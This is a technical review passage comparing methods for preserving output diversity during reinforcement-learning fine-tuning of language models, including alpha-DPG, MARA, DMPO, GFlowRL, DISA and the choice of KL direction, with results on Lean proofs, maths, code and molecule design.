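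The premise entropies correspond to about 63 equally common premises for the base model, 13 for GRPO and 48 for α = 0.25. Variety in tactics, the commands that break a proof goal into simpler ones, followed the same pattern. Models with more variety generally had higher pass@256 and lower pass@1. However, the counts include failed attempts, so failing in many different ways also raises them. On one test problem, GRPO produced 16 identical proofs. Every method's proofs of that problem were already likely under the base model, which suggests that training reweighted existing solutions more than it found new ones.

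The advantage of α-DPG over the best alternatives is modest. GRPO with the rarity bonus scored nearly the same as α-DPG with α = 0.9. This baseline and pass@k training also used only 16 problems per step, with 32 attempts each, while α-DPG used 128 problems with four attempts each.

Low α may improve coverage partly by giving hard problems more weight, and not only by preserving variety. Let ρ be the model's success rate on a problem. While the model keeps the base model's mix of correct proofs, each correct proof has a target-to-model ratio of 1/ρ, and the α-DPG update is the ordinary policy gradient multiplied by ρ^−(1 − α). For a problem that the model solves once in 100 attempts, this factor is about 32 at α = 0.25 (before capping) and about 1 at α = 0.999. MaxRL weights hard problems in a similar way, and this weighting alone could raise pass@256.

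The way Kruszewski and colleagues estimated Z(x) makes this explanation more plausible. They computed the estimate from the four attempts sampled for each problem. If they used only those four, the only correct proof in a group always has an estimated ratio of 4, however likely it is under the base model, because its own probability ratio appears in both the numerator and the estimate of Z(x). Training could then restore the base model's proportions only in groups with at least two correct proofs. Estimating Z(x) from 128 base-model attempts instead gave no clear improvement.

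Kruszewski and colleagues acknowledge that α-DPG is unstable without clipping when α is about 0.5 or lower, and that their evidence comes mainly from one task and one base model. They leave code generation and larger model families to future work.

### Is the target or the divergence to blame?

Kruszewski and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the divergence that training minimises. They argue that the filtered model is a good target because it keeps every correct answer in its original proportion. Reinforcement learning has nearly the same target when β is small, but it minimises reverse KL, which only weakly penalises a model for missing parts of the target. They say the problem arises when gradient descent fits the target "within a restricted parametric family".

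GX-Chen and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the target distribution. They argue that a flexible model can match a varied target under either direction of KL, so the first thing to check is whether the target is varied. They base this on the ratio formula from the theory section, which shows that the tilt turns small reward gaps into very large probability ratios and keeps the base model's preferences among equally rewarded answers. Replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus gives equally rewarded answers equal probability but leaves the exponential effect of reward gaps. In their summary of the ICLR 2026 version, they conclude that the objective causes collapse whichever algorithm optimises it.

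The dispute is partly about what counts as diverse. For GX-Chen and colleagues, a diverse target gives high probability to every high-reward output, while for Kruszewski and colleagues, it preserves the base model's variety. If the base model produces one correct proof 15 times as often as another, the filtered model meets only Kruszewski and colleagues' standard.

The target can't explain the fall in pass@256 in the Lean experiment. With a yes-or-no reward, the tilt raises the success rate on every problem that the base model solves only some of the time. A model that matched the tilt would therefore have a pass@k at least as high as the base model's for every k. GRPO without a KL penalty has many possible optima, but a model at any of them would solve every solvable problem. The fall must therefore come from imperfect training, limited capacity or poor generalisation to the 200 held-out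 problems. Both theories describe the best distribution for a given prompt, so they explain little about generalisation.

A third explanation comes from *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which blames the maximisation of expected reward. On this view, a KL penalty merely opposes the pressure to collapse and needs careful tuning. The proposed remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides the reward r(o) for an outcome o by the model's probability p(o) of producing it. If training treats that ratio as a fixed weight, the expected update is

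Σ p(o)·(r(o)/p(o))·∇log p(o) = Σ r(o)·∇log p(o)

This is the gradient of Σ r(o)·log p(o), a sum that is greatest when p(o) is proportional to r(o). The remedy therefore amounts to forward-KL training toward a new target, in which equally rewarded outcomes are equally likely. Because it changes both the direction of the KL divergence and the target, its success would not show which of the two had caused the collapse.

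### MARA

GX-Chen and colleagues propose to change the target by changing the reward, and call the method Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). It sets a threshold τ for a good output and picks an anchor z, the good output with the highest base probability. Outputs below the threshold keep their rewards. A good output y gets the new reward

R̄(y) = R(z) + β·(log π0(z) − log π0(y))

Substituting this into the tilt gives

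π0(y)·exp(R̄(y)/β) = π0(z)·exp(R(z)/β)

The right-hand side doesn't depend on y, so every good output has the same target probability. In the three-output example at β = 0.5, with a threshold of 1, B and C are good outputs and B is the anchor. C's reward falls from 3 to 2.70, which changes the probabilities of A, B and C from 0.10, 0.32 and 0.58 to 0.13, 0.43 and 0.43. In practice, the anchor comes from the current batch.

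In the first language-model test, Qwen2.5-3B had to generate a random integer, either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either answer in the right format. With ordinary KL-regularised training, all but one of the runs collapsed to a single answer, across several values of β and random seeds. Many MARA runs produced the two answers almost equally often, and MARA was as accurate as ordinary training.

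The second test trained Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended requests using a learned reward, and a second reward model scored the answers to separate test prompts. The closest baseline is RLOO, because MARA used a similar algorithm. RLOO is a policy-gradient method that compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers in its group.

| Model | Training reward | Second reward model | N-gram diversity | Semantic diversity | Distinct answers |
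|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse-KL penalty | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward-KL penalty | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

The standard errors are about 0.25 for distinct answers and 0.1 for the second reward model. MARA's improvement over RLOO with a forward-KL penalty is therefore probably real, while the improvement with a reverse-KL penalty may be noise. The measures of diversity also disagree, since the base model had the lowest variety in word sequences but the highest in meaning.

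In drug design, GX-Chen and colleagues added MARA to REINVENT, an established reinforcement-learning method for generating molecules. Across two tasks and two reward thresholds, the average number of unique high-reward molecules rose by 4 to 12 per cent. The number of structurally different groups of molecules did not rise consistently.

These tests don't show how MARA would do on long proofs. Its exact target gives every acceptable text the same probability, however odd. A Lean proof remains valid when someone adds a comment, and there are vastly more long comments than short ones, so nearly all of the target's probability would go to proofs padded with meaningless comments. A small β and a limited training run may keep a model far from that target. For long outputs, equalising probability across strategies would make more sense, but that requires a way to recognise them.

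### Observations that could separate the explanations

If the target is responsible for a loss of diversity, the ratio between two equally correct answers should stay at its base-model value for every β. If the ratio changes, training has moved the model away from its target. The experiment with 1 and 2 points to a training failure. Most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, which the base model preferred, but apparently some settled on 2. The target favours 1, so it can't explain those runs, but sampling noise can, because few batches contain an answer once it becomes rare.

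Better optimisation, through larger batches and longer training, should also help to separate the explanations, because it would worsen collapse if the target were narrow and reduce it if the fit were poor. Dymetman's small experiment with exact gradients shows poor fit, because training at small β collapsed even when the model could represent the filtered model exactly.

Kruszewski and colleagues suggest starting with a low α and raising it during training. If the final model had greater coverage than one trained at high α throughout, that would show that the training path affects coverage. If the two models had the same coverage, it would more likely be determined by the best fit the network can represent under the high-α divergence.

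Both explanations can be true. When Kruszewski and colleagues varied the divergence but kept the target fixed, pass@256 ranged from 81.5 to 88.5 per cent. GX-Chen and colleagues changed the target without changing the form of the training objective, and the model kept producing both answers. The target matters most when good answers have unequal rewards or when the base model strongly favours one of them. For yes-or-no rewards and solutions that the base model already produces, the Lean results give more reason to examine how training approaches the target.

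### DMPO, FlowRL, GFlowRL and DISA

Several methods are meant to preserve variety in mathematical reasoning by matching a reward-based distribution. FlowRL uses trajectory balance with a learned estimate of log Z(x). GFlowRL replaces that estimate with a group average, and DISA calculates the estimate before training. Distribution-Matching Policy Optimization (DMPO) adds a group-matching loss to GRPO. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on the same six mathematics benchmarks, including AIME 2024 and 2025 and MATH-500.

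| Study | Starting model | GRPO | FlowRL | Proposed method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Mode Collapse* | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 42.5 | 40.2 | DMPO: 44.5 |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 32.5 | 35.6 | GFlowRL: 40.9 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 32.8 | 33.2 | DISA: 33.5 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | 49.4 | 64.8 | DISA: 65.5 |

FlowRL's advantage over GRPO ranges from −2.3 to 15.4 points, so its benefit depends heavily on the model and the training set-up. The largest gap is probably due more to GRPO's settings than to distribution matching. GSPO, which also maximises reward, scored 62.7 per cent on the same Qwen3 model, within three points of DISA.

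#### DMPO

For each prompt, DMPO samples a group of answers and builds a target proportional to exp(r/α), where α here is a temperature. It compares the target with the model's relative probabilities within the group and adds the mean squared difference to GRPO's loss. *Beyond Mode Collapse* presents this as an approximation to forward KL. The target contains no base-model probabilities, although the GRPO part of the loss includes a KL penalty toward a reference model.

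The loss uses the average log-probability per token, which makes the target much sharper. Suppose two answers are each 400 tokens long, about the length DMPO's trained models produced, and their rewards differ by 0.5. At α = 1, an exact match requires their average log-probabilities to differ by 0.5 per token, which makes the better answer e^200 times as likely. The paper's claim that an exact match makes the model sample in proportion to exp(r/α) is therefore wrong for this loss. An exact match would instead put almost all the probability on the best answers in the group.

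The main tests used hard optimisation problems, such as finding a short route through a set of cities. The quality ratio compares each valid solution with one from a conventional solver, and invalid solutions score zero. DMPO scored 43.9 per cent on text problems, compared with 40.1 for GRPO, and 43.1 per cent on problems with images, compared with 38.4. On the image problems, the matching loss without GRPO scored 38.5, almost the same as GRPO alone, so that gain came from combining the two.

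These results show that the solutions improved, but not that they became more diverse. A model that always returned the same optimal route would have a perfect quality ratio. The main comparison includes neither pass@k nor a count of distinct solutions, and DMPO's entropy was lower than GRPO's. *Beyond Mode Collapse* interprets the lower entropy as "structured diversity", but lower entropy would also fit a model that concentrates on fewer good answers.

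#### GFlowRL

Liu and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on programming problems. They measured average accuracy and pass@16, given here in per cent, on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent competition problems.

| Method | Average accuracy | Pass@16 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30.7 | 49.5 | 18.8 |
| PPO | 35.1 | 54.5 | 19.4 |
| GRPO | 32.8 | 52.3 | 19.6 |
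| FlowRL | 37.4 | 56.3 | 18.8 |
| GFlowRL | 38.6 | 58.1 | 19.4 |

GFlowRL has the highest pass@16, but it gains about as much from extra attempts as every other method does. GRPO also beats the base model at 16 attempts, unlike in the Lean experiment, where the base model had caught up by then. Sixteen attempts may be too few to reveal the loss of rare solutions.

In a separate measurement, the language model o4-mini rated the diversity of solutions from 1 to 5. Average scores were 1.15 for PPO, 1.21 for GRPO, 2.64 for FlowRL and 3.93 for GFlowRL. The variance across five runs was about 0.53, a standard deviation of about 0.7, so GFlowRL's lead over GRPO is unlikely to be noise in the judging. It is less clear whether the extra diversity helps solve more problems.

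Accuracy gains may also come from techniques other than distribution matching. Removing GFlowRL's clipping lowered its mathematics average from 40.9 to 37.0, eliminating most of its lead over FlowRL. On larger models, GFlowRL led GRPO by 2.5 points with Qwen3-30B-A3B and by 1.0 point with Qwen3-235B-A22B, where GFlowRL trained for 30 steps and GRPO for 100. FlowRL did not converge on either model.

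#### DISA

On programming problems, DISA's pass@16 was 31.4 per cent, compared with 30.9 for FlowRL, 29.9 for GSPO and 27.7 for GRPO. On a scale from 1 to 5, a language-model judge rated the variety of strategies on AIME problems at 3.72 for DISA, 3.40 for FlowRL and about 3.0 for GRPO and GSPO. These scores aren't comparable with Liu and colleagues' ratings, in which GRPO received 1.21.

DISA uses answers from a 235-billion-parameter model to estimate Z(x), an advantage the reinforcement-learning baselines lack. Wang and colleagues partly control for this by fine-tuning the starting model directly on the same answers, and DISA scored up to 13.8 points higher than the resulting model. The small gap between DISA and FlowRL is a better measure of what the offline estimate adds, since the two methods otherwise use nearly the same loss.

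#### The missing KL comparison

All the trajectory-balance methods include log(πθ/π0) in their loss, which pulls the model toward the base model's distribution, so a fair test of distribution matching would compare them with reinforcement learning at several strengths of KL penalty. Liu and colleagues write the PPO and GRPO objective as plain expected reward and trained the baselines with the default settings of existing software. Wang and colleagues describe GRPO with clipping but no KL term. These comparisons don't show how much of the extra variety a simple KL penalty would have preserved.

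The Lean experiment includes a GRPO model trained with a strong penalty (coefficient 0.1). It came within three test problems of the best α-DPG model on pass@256, though its pass@1 was 1.4 points lower. Staying close to the base model, by whatever method, may therefore provide much of the protection against losing solutions.

### The direction of the KL penalty

Another way to protect variety is to change the penalty from reverse KL, KL(πθ||π0), to forward KL, KL(π0||πθ). In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used forward-KL and Jensen–Shannon penalties in their method, DPH-RL. They report that it improved both pass@1 and pass@k on mathematics and on generating database queries, with less forgetting on other tasks. They argue that the usual reverse-KL penalty speeds up the loss of variety.

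The Lean results contradict that argument in at least one setting. Adding a reverse-KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.1 raised GRPO's pass@256 from 81.0 to 87.0 per cent but lowered its pass@1 by more than nine points. With MARA and a learned reward, the reverse-KL penalty gave a slightly higher training reward than the forward-KL penalty. The forward-KL penalty gave a higher score from the second reward model, but only by about one standard error.

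Two other comparisons of divergences kept the target distribution fixed and changed how the model was trained to match it, so they don't show which penalty to add to a reward. Kulkarni and colleagues found that rewards based on KL or Jensen–Shannon matched non-uniform targets more closely than a squared-error reward did. In the Lean experiment, divergences close to reverse KL gave the highest pass@1.

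Changing the direction of a KL penalty usually changes the target, but with yes-or-no rewards, forward- and reverse-KL penalties have the same optimum at the same success rate, as the theory section showed. If a forward-KL penalty preserves a wider variety of correct answers on mathematics at equal accuracy, the difference must come from training.

A likely reason is that DPH-RL computes its penalty on outputs from the initial model, which Li and colleagues compare to rehearsal. Those outputs can include a correct answer that the current model has almost stopped producing, and training on that answer raises its probability again. A reverse-KL penalty estimated from the current model's outputs can't do this until the model samples the answer. However, the initial model's outputs also include wrong answers, and a forward-KL penalty preserves those too unless training filters them out.
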